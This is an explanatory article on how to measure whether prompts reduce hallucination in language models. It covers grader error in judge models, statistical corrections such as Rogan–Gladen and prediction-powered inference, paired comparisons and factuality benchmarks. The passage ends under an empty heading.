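# Measuring whether prompts reduce hallucination in language models, and how self-assessment and judge models can mislead

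## What it means to say that a prompt reduces hallucination

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that writes text. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers (the weights) until it is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. A prompt is the text that a person or another program gives the model to work from. It can include a question, instructions on how to answer it, and sometimes a long document. The model answers by continuing the prompt one piece at a time.

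A hallucination is false or made-up content that a model states as fact. It is also a fabrication if the model invents something, such as a journal article, a quotation or a court case. Many researchers use "hallucination" more loosely. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from openly expressed uncertainty, and 4 said their own work had done so. One team's hallucination rate may therefore include answers like "I'm not sure" that another team's leaves out.

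### Why false sentences come out fluent

Language models are trained to predict text well. A false sentence can be as well written as a true one, so grammar and tone don't show which is which. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) treats the model as assigning a probability $P(y \mid x)$ to an output $y$ given a prompt $x$. A hallucination appears when the model gives a false continuation a higher probability than the true one.

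In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. A model can learn to spell well from enough text because spelling follows patterns, but nothing about a name predicts a birthday, and for every right date there are 364 wrong ones that read just as naturally.

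Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound. If one uses the model's own probabilities to sort statements into valid and invalid, the model's rate of generating errors is at least twice its error rate at sorting, up to some correction terms. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, this means that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays after this first stage of training.

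Later training often encourages the model to guess, though it could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam that gives no marks for a blank, where guessing is always the better strategy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". Developers also train models on human ratings, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

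Alongside these explanations, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. The sensible goal would then be to reduce hallucination, since eliminating it would be impossible. The paper also cites evidence that models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. If they do, a prompt might make a model more cautious than it is by default.

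### The main prompting strategies

A prompting strategy changes the instructions or the context but not the model's weights. The simplest strategy is to permit the model to abstain by telling it that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. This helps when the model would otherwise have guessed wrong, but it can also lead the model to abstain on some questions it would have answered correctly.

Prompts can also warn against mistakes or penalize them, from a plain "do not invent facts" to an announced scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues propose adding "Answer only if you are > t confident" to test questions, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a loss of $t/(1-t)$ for a mistake, which is 9 points at $t=0.9$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of $p-(1-p)\,t/(1-t)$, which is above zero exactly when $p>t$.

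Users can ask the model to support each claim with a citation or an exact quotation. The aim is for the model to leave out unsupported claims and for readers to be able to check the rest, though the model may fabricate the citations. In chain-of-thought prompting, users ask the model to write out its reasoning step by step before it answers. This can prevent mistakes in problems with several steps, and readers can inspect the reasoning when an answer looks wrong.

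In self-checking and revision, the model drafts an answer, looks for errors in it and rewrites it. *Towards Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models via Self-Reflection* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with more steps for medical questions. The model first writes down background knowledge and revises it until its factuality score passes a threshold. It then drafts an answer and revises it in a similar loop for consistency with that background.

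Supplying reference material means putting documents into the prompt, usually with an instruction to rely on them. When software searches for the documents automatically, the method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Unlike the other strategies, supplying reference material gives the model information it may not have had.

Model developers recommend most of these. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for people who build on its Claude models, first advises letting the model admit uncertainty, which it says "can drastically reduce false information." An earlier version added that the techniques do not eliminate hallucinations entirely. Neither version gives a figure for the reduction or specifies the questions and the ordinary prompt used for comparison.

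The advice is at least plausible. Kim and colleagues took trivia questions that two small open models had answered wrongly and asked each one again in about ten paraphrases, under several instructions. When the instructions only asked for an answer, 36% of the questions drew a confident wrong answer every time. When an added instruction invited "I don't know", that share fell to 4%, and the share of questions labelled uncertain rose from 2% to 32%. A question was labelled uncertain if at least one attempt expressed uncertainty and none was correct, so the drop from 36% to 4% is not a ninefold cut in false answers. The share of questions answered correctly in at least one rewording hardly changed, from 62% to 64%.

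### Two prompts and one grader

To quantify a claim like Anthropic's, a study needs a baseline prompt (the ordinary one) and a test prompt (the one claimed to reduce hallucination). The researchers run both prompts on the same model with the same questions, then apply the same grader, meaning whatever decides whether an answer contains a hallucination, to both sets of answers. If the model or the questions change along with the prompt, the improvement may come from a better model or easier questions. Even with everything held fixed, a grader that makes more errors on one prompt's answers than on the other's will distort the result.

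Let $h_B$ be the hallucination rate, the share of answers that contain a hallucination, with the baseline prompt, and $h_T$ the rate with the test prompt. The absolute reduction is $h_B-h_T$, in percentage points, and the relative reduction is $(h_B-h_T)/h_B$. If the rate falls from 40% to 30%, the absolute reduction is 10 points and the relative reduction is 25%. A fall from 4% to 3% is also a 25% relative reduction, but it means one fewer hallucinated answer per hundred instead of ten. "Hallucinations fell by 25%" describes both cases, so readers need both rates to tell them apart.

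Anh-Hoang and colleagues offer a related measure, prompt sensitivity, which is the average distance between a model's hallucination rate under each prompt and its mean rate over all the prompts. In the 40% and 30% example, it is 5 points. For the median model in their tests it was about 8 points, so wording can matter a good deal. But the measure doesn't show direction, so a prompt that makes hallucination worse raises it just as much as one that helps.

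### True, or supported by the reference?

The grader also needs a standard, such as factual correctness or reference faithfulness. An answer fails on factual correctness only if it contradicts the reference or states something false, but it fails on reference faithfulness if it contains anything that the supplied reference does not support.

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give a neat example. A user asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The model names the right author and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail missing from the reference. Jane Austen did finish a first version of the novel that year, so the answer passes on factual correctness. It fails on reference faithfulness. (The reverse can happen too: if the reference contains a mistake, an answer that repeats it is faithful and false.)

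The measured reduction can therefore depend on whether the grader checks faithfulness or factual correctness. Suppose the test prompt adds "use only the passage below", and the model stops including true details that aren't in the passage, such as the 1797 date, but makes just as many factual errors as before. A faithfulness grader will record a large drop in hallucination, while a factual-correctness grader will record none. For a summary of a patient's notes, the faithfulness result may be the one that matters, because the summary should contain only what is in the notes. For a general question, that result would be misleading, because the model still makes as many factual errors.

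### Kinds of grader

Six kinds of grader appear in studies of prompting:

- An answer key lists the correct answer to each question, and a person or a program compares the model's answer with it.
- A claim-by-claim fact check splits a long answer into separate statements and looks for evidence on each.
- A citation look-up searches for every source the model names, to find out whether it exists and whether it supports the text.
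- Human graders read the answers and label the errors, sometimes as experts in the subject and sometimes as paid crowd workers.
- Self-assessment uses the answering model's own report on whether its answer is right, or how sure it is.
- A judge model is a language model, either a different one or the same one again, that grades the answers.

Studies often mix them.

### A healthcare review and its percentages

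*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026) reviews 44 studies published between January 2019 and April 2025. Its main table gives a percentage or a range for each method in a column headed "Reduction in Hallucinations", which makes the methods seem easy to rank. But the text of the review describes several of these figures as something other than a reduction in hallucinations.

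| Method | Figure in the "reduction" column | What the review's text calls it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-augmented generation | 30–50% | Reduction in factual errors |
| Knowledge graphs (structured databases of medical facts) | 25–45% | Reduction in hallucination rates |
| Self-reflection | 20–35% | Improvement in factual accuracy |
| Chain-of-Medical-Thought | 38% | Reduction in "catastrophic" hallucinations only |
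| Human experts checking output | 85–95% | Overall accuracy |
| Specialised training | 15–25% | Reduction in hallucinations, for one training method |
| Red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke errors) | 20–40% | Improvement in detecting hallucinations |

The reduction in errors depends on the accuracy before a change as well as after it. If accuracy was 80% before the experts stepped in and 90% afterwards, errors fell from 20% to 10%, which is a reduction of half, not 90%. A percentage improvement in accuracy doesn't determine the reduction in errors either. Accuracy improves by 25% whether it rises from 60% to 75% or from 20% to 25%, but the first rise removes more than a third of the errors and the second removes about one in sixteen. Detection can improve without changing the number of hallucinations that the model produces.

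Basu and Huynh did not pool the results in a meta-analysis because the designs, outcomes and metrics differed too much. For the same reason, the rows of the table cannot be ranked. Several rows do not concern prompts, and none of the figures describes a current model because the search ended in April 2025.

The studies differ even more than the table suggests. The 38% comes from *CoMT*, in which Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models that write radiology reports, changing their weights. Two judge models, GPT-4 and Gemini, graded the reports, and three doctors settled disagreements. Each sentence scored 0 for a catastrophic error, 0.3 or 0.6 for a lesser one, and 1 for a correct statement. "Catastrophic" errors included diseases left out of a report as well as diseases made up, so part of the improvement came from fewer omissions, which are not hallucinations in the ordinary sense.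 The average score across five models and two datasets rose by 0.02 to 0.08.

The review also credits a 40–60% reduction to Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*. In this non-medical experiment, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write articles on 150 topics from sport, music, politics and other fields, and used web searches to check and repair doubtful sentences as the model wrote. They then graded the first five sentences of each article themselves. Hallucinated sentences fell from 47.5% to 14.5%, a relative reduction of 69%. Because the researchers did their own checking against the web, this is fairly strong evidence of an improvement, but the system included a search engine, so the result shows little about what wording alone can do.

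Ji and colleagues' self-reflection loop comes closer to a test of prompting, because the models' weights stayed fixed. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, crowd workers marked a sentence as inconsistent with the facts if it contradicted the reference or relevant websites, or if they could not verify it there. This measure combines factual correctness with faithfulness to the reference. The share of inconsistent sentences fell by 1.31 points for Vicuna (from 8.69% to 7.38%) and by 1.73 points for ChatGPT (from 8.06% to 6.33%), which are relative reductions of 15% and 21%.

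The changes were larger on the same study's automatic graders. One grader scores whether an answer follows from the reference, on a scale from −1 to 1. On PubMedQA, the average score for a third model, Alpaca-LoRA, rose from 0.09 to 0.46. Another grader, a consistency score called CTRLEval, deserves less weight because the loop used it to decide when an answer needed another revision, so the final score was almost certain to improve.

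*Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026) reports accuracy on multiple-choice questions, scored against an answer key, before and after a self-reflection prompt. On the MedQA exam questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 87.8% to 88.8%, which cut its errors by about 8%. On PubMedQA, its accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.0%, and the smaller GPT-4o mini's fell from 71.6% to 69.6%. Ji and colleagues also measured self-reflection on PubMedQA, but their result points in the opposite direction. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the studies used different models and reflection procedures, and a wrong multiple-choice answer is not the same thing as a false sentence.

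## How grader errors and chance change a measured reduction

All the graders in these studies make mistakes. A little algebra shows that the effect of these mistakes on a measured reduction depends mostly on whether the grader errs equally often on both prompts.

### The measured rate

Two numbers describe a grader's mistakes. The detection rate $s$ is the share of truly hallucinated answers that it flags, and the false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of sound answers that it wrongly flags. If the true hallucination rate is $h$, the grader flags a share $s$ of the hallucinated answers and a share $f$ of the rest, so the measured rate is

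$$m = s\,h + f\,(1-h) = f + (s-f)\,h.$$

If $h=40\%$, $s=0.9$ and $f=0.05$, the grader catches 36 of the 40 hallucinated answers in every hundred and wrongly flags 3 of the 60 sound ones, giving a measured rate of 39%. This is close to the true rate only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. At a true rate of 2%, the same grader would give a measured rate of 6.7%.

A common defence of an imperfect grader is that it treats both prompts alike, so the comparison is still fair. If $s$ and $f$ really are the same for both prompts, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

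$$m_B - m_T = (s-f)(h_B-h_T).$$

Since $s-f$ is at most 1, the measured drop can't be larger than the true one. If the test prompt lowers the true rate from 40% to 36%, the grader reports a fall from 39% to 35.6%, which is 3.4 points instead of 4. The relative reduction shrinks as well, from 10% to 8.7%. (With no false alarms it would come out exactly right, because the grader would then understate both rates by the same factor.)

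So, apart from chance, these grader errors don't inflate the measured reduction, but they can hide a real one. With $s=0.5$ and $f=0.3$, a true drop of 10 points is measured as 2, and a study with a few hundred questions would probably miss it.

### When the errors differ between prompts

A test prompt changes how the answers are written as well as how often they are false. The model may hedge more, write less or add citations, and any of these could affect how many false answers a judge model detects. Suppose the detection rate falls to 0.6 on the test prompt's answers while everything else stays the same. The measured rate is then $0.6 \times 36\% + 0.05 \times 64\% = 24.8\%$. The measured drop is 14.2 points, or 36% in relative terms, while the true drop is 4 points, or 10%.

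With separate error rates for each prompt, the measured drop has three parts:

$$m_B-m_T=(s_B-f_B)(h_B-h_T)+(s_B-s_T)\,h_T+(f_B-f_T)(1-h_T).$$

Here the true improvement contributes 3.4 points, the change in detection contributes 10.8, and the change in false alarms contributes nothing. When hallucination is rare, nearly all the answers are sound, so a change in the false-alarm rate affects the measured drop more than an equal change in the detection rate. At $h_T=5\%$, a five-point fall in the false-alarm rate adds 4.75 points to the measured drop, while a five-point fall in the detection rate adds only 0.25.

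Unequal grader error can also make a good prompt look bad. A prompt that asks for specific, checkable claims might make the false ones easier to spot. If the share of false claims the grader detects rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the measured rate rises from 27% to 35.6% even though the true rate fell from 40% to 36%.

The detection rate can change between prompts even when the grader treats each kind of answer the same way under both. Suppose the grader catches all blatant hallucinations and 60% of subtle ones, with $f=0.05$ throughout. Per 100 answers, the test prompt removes 10 blatant hallucinations and introduces 6 subtle ones. The true drop is 4 points, but the measured drop is $10\times0.95-6\times0.55=6.2$.

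In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked the same models the same questions using 12 differently worded templates. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, they first scored the models automatically, taking whichever option the model gave the highest probability as its answer. With this scorer, the accuracy of one model, Gemma 2, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. A judge model that compared the written answers with the answer key found almost no variation (a standard deviation of half a point), and human graders largely agreed with the judge. Most of the apparent effect of wording therefore came from the scorer. The judge had the answer key, so its good performance here doesn't show how well a judge would do without one.

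Judging is harder without a reference answer. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) studied coding agents, which are language models that write and run software to complete a task. Li asked three judge models whether older and newer versions of agents, in 20 pairs, had fixed each of 250 reported software problems, then checked the verdicts against the projects' own tests. In 32 of the 60 comparisons, Li detected that a difference in the judge's error between the two versions contributed to the measured change. In simulations of a judge that treated all agents alike, about 1% of comparisons showed such a contribution.

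Judges also accepted faulty code more often when it came from a stronger agent, and on average they overstated the newer version's gain by 2.8 points. In one case the tests showed a change of −0.4 points, while grades from two of the judges showed gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points. In eight of the 60 comparisons, the judges' grades showed a statistically clear improvement that the tests did not establish, and in three they missed one that the tests did establish.

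The judges still put the full set of 35 agents in roughly the right order, and their typical error in a comparison was 3.8 points. An error of that size matters little for a 30-point reduction but could account for almost all of a 4-point one.

### Correcting the measured rate

If a researcher knows $s$ and $f$, the obvious remedy is to solve the formula for the true rate:

$$h=\frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

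This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. To estimate $s$ and $f$, researchers need a calibration sample, a small set of answers that both people and the judge have graded. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply the correction to judge models and work out how uncertain the result is. They treat "correct" as the positive result, so in the notation used here their sensitivity is $1-f$, their specificity is $s$, and the accuracy they estimate is $1-h$.

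In this notation, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{s-f}\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}+\frac{h^2\,s(1-s)}{a}+\frac{(1-h)^2f(1-f)}{b}},$$

where $n$ is the number of answers that only the judge grades, and the calibration sample contains $a$ hallucinated answers and $b$ sound ones. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate (Lee and colleagues add adjustments for small samples). Grading more answers with the judge shrinks only the first term under the root. The other two shrink only if people label more answers, and a small $s-f$ magnifies everything.

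Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 calibration examples bring the full width of the interval below 10 points, but 200 is not a general rule. In that example the judge marks 30% of answers correct, with $s=0.7$ and $f=0.1$, so the corrected accuracy is exactly zero and the method cuts off the part of the interval below zero. For the same judge and a true hallucination rate of 50%, the formula above gives about 640 examples, even with an unlimited supply of judge-graded answers.

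Comparing two prompts takes even more labeled answers. In the worked example with unequal detection, suppose the judge grades 1,000 answers to each prompt and people label another 200 for each, half hallucinated and half sound. The corrected drop is 4 points, give or take about 11. If the researchers ignored the judge and had people grade 200 random answers to each prompt, the margin would be about 9.5 points, so the judge adds nothing in this case.

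A judge's accuracy therefore determines whether it is worth using. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, a judge that is equally good at recognizing hallucinated and sound answers must get more than about 85% of each right before calibrating it can give a better estimate than using the same human labels alone. Even then, the calibrated judge does better only when the true rate is not too far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another test set.

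*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that if a judge is no more accurate than the systems it grades, using it and correcting its bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

### Borrowed error rates

Calibrating the judge only on the baseline prompt's answers reduces labelling costs, but using those error rates for both prompts can make the measured drop less accurate. In the worked example, the baseline's corrected rate is $(39\%-5\%)/0.85=40\%$, which is right, but the test prompt's is $(24.8\%-5\%)/0.85=23.3\%$, so the drop grows from 14.2 points to 16.7. Using the test prompt's own detection rate gives $(24.8\%-5\%)/0.55=36\%$, which recovers the true 4-point drop.

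The correction removes the shrinkage, but it also divides the part due to unequal error by $s-f$. Before correction, 0.6 points of shrinkage partly offset the 10.8 points of unequal error, so the total error was 10.2 points. After correction, it is $10.8/0.85=12.7$ points.

When Li corrected each newer coding agent's score with error rates from the older version, the average error rose from 3.8 points to 19.5. The judges missed between 40% and 66% of the faulty solutions from a typical agent, so $s-f$ was only around 0.2 to 0.4. Dividing by such a small number magnified both the difference in error rates between versions and the sampling noise.

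In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) examined the same problem for comparisons between models. Two fairly small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions with written reasoning. Fiedler removed the final answer letter and asked a judge model whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key showed which answers were right. Fiedler used a third of the questions as the calibration sample and the rest to test the estimates.

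Fiedler proposes two diagnostics. The first is Youden's index, $J=s-f$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The second is $\Delta J$, the difference in $J$ between the two models. If $\Delta J$ is clearly different from zero, the models should not share a calibration sample.

On the biology questions, both diagnostics indicated a problem. With Mistral Large as the judge, $J$ was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The judge rejected about 25% of Gemma's right answers but only about 1% of Qwen's. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but it scored 12.7 points lower on the judge's raw verdicts.

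| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference, twice the labels | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

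Some of the judge's "errors" may be fair criticism. A model can pick the right letter after bad reasoning, and Fiedler's answer key counts that as correct, but the judge was told to reject it. The numbers therefore combine the judge's mistakes with a difference in standards. Both make the judge's scores equally misleading as estimates of accuracy.

A comparison can also be wrong when it passes the diagnostics. On the mathematics questions, with the same judge, $J$ was 0.40 and 0.52 for the two models, and the interval for $\Delta J$ included zero. Gemma was actually 0.3 points more accurate, but it scored 4.6 points lower on the raw verdicts, and the correction with shared error rates widened that gap to 8.9 points. The intervals for both the raw and corrected gaps excluded zero.

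Fiedler compared models, so applying this to prompts is an inference. The algebra still holds, because it doesn't depend on why the two sets of answers differ, but the size of the problem may change. Two prompts on one model might produce more similar answers than two models do, which would keep $\Delta J$ small. But Lee and colleagues list response length, style and prompt type among the things that could change a judge's error rates, and prompts meant to reduce hallucination often change all three. Measuring $\Delta J$ requires labeling some answers to each prompt.

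### Prediction-powered inference

Fiedler got the best results from prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them. For one prompt, the estimate is

$$\hat h=\bar h_{\text{lab}}+\lambda\,(m_{\text{rest}}-m_{\text{lab}}),$$

where $\bar h_{\text{lab}}$ is the hallucination rate people found in the labelled sample, $m_{\text{lab}}$ is the judge's rate on that sample, and $m_{\text{rest}}$ is its rate on the remaining answers. Suppose people find hallucinations in 38% of the labelled answers. The judge flags 36% of the same answers and 39% of the rest, so the labelled sample was probably a little cleaner than average. With $\lambda=0.86$, the estimate rises to 40.6%.

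The judge's bias affects both of its rates, so it cancels in the subtraction. The version Fiedler used, PPI++, chooses $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. When the judge is nearly useless, $\lambda$ approaches zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction instead divides by $J$, so its estimate becomes unstable as $J$ approaches zero. This is why the correction with Gemma's own error rates produced an interval more than 100 points wide, while prediction-powered inference at least got the direction right.

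It still overstated Gemma's lead by about 10 points, and both intervals in the table miss the true value. A likely reason is that the judge was so poor on Gemma's answers that $\lambda$ should have been only about 0.08 for them. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the labelled third of the questions, and if Gemma happened to do unusually well on those, the judge's grades could do little to correct the error. On the mathematics questions, where the judge was better, the estimate was −0.9 points, and its interval contained the true value.

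The method needs a random sample of answers to each prompt. If a team labels mostly the answers that look suspicious, the sample will contain too many hallucinations, and Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference then gives a biased estimate. The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this problem if $s$ and $f$ are the same in the sample as in the other answers. When the sample is random, there is usually little reason to prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) give conditions under which prediction-powered estimators are strictly more precise.

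### Chance, and why both prompts need the same questions

Even with a perfect grader, chance affects the measured reduction. If the true rates are again 40% and 36%, and each prompt gets its own 500 questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 6 points. The 4-point improvement would therefore be hard to distinguish from no improvement.

Giving both prompts the same questions helps, because a question that is hard under one prompt tends to be hard under the other. Questions on which both prompts hallucinate, or neither does, say nothing about which prompt is better. What counts is the share $u$ that only the baseline gets wrong and the share $v$ that only the test prompt gets wrong. The reduction is $u-v$, with standard error

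$$\sqrt{\frac{u+v-(u-v)^2}{N}}$$

for $N$ questions. If $u=8\%$ and $v=4\%$, the margin with 500 questions is about 3 points, half what it was, and the improvement becomes distinguishable from zero.

McNemar's test uses the same idea and works for small samples. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* reports a 2026 comparison of prompts in which one prompt raised the number of flawed items Claude Fable 5.1 rejected from 15 of 20 to 18 of 20. Four items improved and one got worse. If the prompts were equally good, each of those five changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur 38% of the time. The rise from 75% to 90% is therefore weak evidence that the prompt helped, even before allowing for the 40 such tests in the study.

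Studies that compare several prompts also need to correct for multiple comparisons, because each added comparison raises the chance that at least one looks significant by luck. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends combining this correction with pairing. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a published ranking of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant after the correction.

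### Repeated runs and distinct tasks

Language models usually pick each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a sound answer on one run and a hallucination on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this run-to-run noise from the noise due to which questions the researchers happened to choose. For a measured rate, with $N$ questions and $K$ runs of each, the variance is

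$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NK}.$$

More runs per question shrink only the second term. Suppose the true rate across questions is 40%, with $\sigma^2_{\text{question}}=0.16$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}=0.08$. Asking 100 questions once each estimates that rate with a standard error of about 5 points, while asking one question 100 times gives a standard error of 40 points. Estimates of a reduction have the same problem, since a prompt may help a lot on one task and not at all on another. An industrial study that repeated one task 100 times can measure a prompt's effect on that task precisely, but it provides very little evidence about other tasks.

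Repeated runs are still useful when there are plenty of questions. Wang found that, in paired comparisons, run-to-run noise was usually larger than noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models had to differ by about 11 points for a significant result without pairing. Pairing lowered this threshold to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over many runs lowered it to between 2 and 4. Comparing two prompts on one model could detect even smaller differences, because pairing helps more when the two systems are more alike.

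### Trivial rewording

A test prompt differs from the baseline in its wording as well as in what it asks the model to do. If changing a few words moves the score by several points, a small reduction may come from the wording rather than from telling the model to admit uncertainty or check its work.

Estimates of this effect vary across recent studies, all of which measured accuracy. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tried four wordings of the prompt for a large multiple-choice exam, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) paraphrased the questions in six multiple-choice tests. The gap between the best and worst paraphrase averaged 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Typos and spacing errors produced larger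 gaps, of 6.5 and 9.3 points. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the variation may be run-to-run noise.

Much larger figures also circulate, but they measure how easily individual answers change rather than how much a total score moves. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded each test problem about 20 times on average without changing its answer. Phi-4, a small open model, got 93.4% of a set of school mathematics problems right in their original wording, but only 38.2% right in every wording and 99.2% right in at least one. Across all the models and tests, the gap between the last two measures averaged 74.7 points. A single wrong answer is enough for a problem to fail the stricter measure, so the gap doesn't mean that rewording a whole test would move its total score by 75 points.

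In a prompting study, wording alone could plausibly move the total by between a fraction of a point and about six points, depending on the model. Adding questions won't reduce this effect, because every question uses the same wording. Messing points out that more questions shrink the usual standard error but not the uncertainty from the choice of prompt and judge. In Messing's safety and political-ideology data, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that accounted for such choices. In the safety data, the choice of judge mattered far more than wording, which contributed less than 0.5% of the variance. Researchers can reduce the effect of wording by averaging results over several versions of both the baseline and the test prompt.

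### Picking the best of many prompts

People rarely try just one prompt, and choosing the best of several can produce an apparent reduction by chance. Suppose someone tests twenty prompts that have no effect, so the true hallucination rate is 40% with each. They test each prompt on a separate set of 200 questions and grade every answer correctly. The standard error of each measured rate is $\sqrt{0.4\times0.6/200}$, or about 3.5 percentage points. The lowest of twenty such rates is on average 1.87 standard errors, or about 6.5 points, below the true rate. The best prompt will therefore have a measured rate of around 33.5%, which looks like a relative reduction of 16%.

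Using the same 200 questions for all twenty prompts reduces the problem, because easy questions raise every prompt's score equally. If half the variance comes from question difficulty shared by all the prompts, the winner's advantage falls to about 4.6 points.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it is much larger when the test set is small. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and keep the best one if it beat the current instruction. When the choice was based on 16 questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on 600 others not used for choosing. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Most rewrites after the first round made the instruction worse, which left many bad candidates that could win by luck.

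Choosing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring it on another removes this bias, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) also advises doing so. Even a small second set can remove the bias. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the original and final instructions on 64 unused questions gave the correct gain on average, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

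Testing on new questions does not remove grader error, which choosing among prompts can also make worse. Suppose all twenty prompts have a true rate of 40%, but the judge's detection rate varies from 0.8 to 0.95 depending on how each prompt makes the model write. With $f=0.05$, the measured rates run from 35% to 41%, and the prompt whose hallucinations the judge misses most often gets the lowest rate. It will probably win again on new questions, because the same judge will miss the same kind of hallucination. To catch this, people need to grade a random sample of answers to both the winning prompt and the baseline, without knowing which prompt produced which answer.

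## Tests with known answers

The simplest way to make grading more reliable is to ask questions with short, settled answers. A short-answer factuality benchmark is a list of such questions, each stored with its answer. If the question is which element has atomic number 74, the grader labels "tungsten" correct, "tantalum" incorrect and "I don't know" not attempted. A test prompt can reduce incorrect answers by making the model answer correctly more often or decline more often, and the labels show which happened.

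Matching an answer to the key is easy, but a program that looks for the exact word would reject "wolfram" when the key is "tungsten", another name for the same element. Recent benchmarks therefore usually have a judge model do the matching.

### From TruthfulQA to AA-Omniscience

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) built *TruthfulQA* from 817 questions that people often get wrong because of a popular misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false. Because "I have no comment" passed, they also scored whether each answer was informative. The best performer, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged careful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%.

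OpenAI's SimpleQA (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024) has 4,326 questions and uses the three labels above. The question writers looked for questions that GPT-4 models got wrong. GPT-4o answered 38% correctly and declined 1%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 29% correctly and declined 35%. Claude gave fewer correct answers, but it was wrong on 36% of the questions, compared with 61% for GPT-4o.

SimpleQA had some wrong answers in its key, many near-duplicate questions and an uneven mix of topics. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), at Google, cut it to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*, removing duplicates, balancing the topics and rechecking the answers against sources.

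*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) went further and built a penalty for wrong answers into the main score. The benchmark, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, began with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so declining to answer does not lower it. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

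The current version, AA-Omniscience v1.1, dates from October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, it has 3,000 questions. The company dropped questions that had become too easy, removed the 600 it had published, added new ones and corrected questions that were ambiguous or wrong. When announcing the change, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that models score 2 points lower on v1.1 on average. A model's v1 and v1.1 scores therefore don't give a fair before-and-after comparison.

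### Wrong keys and leaked questions

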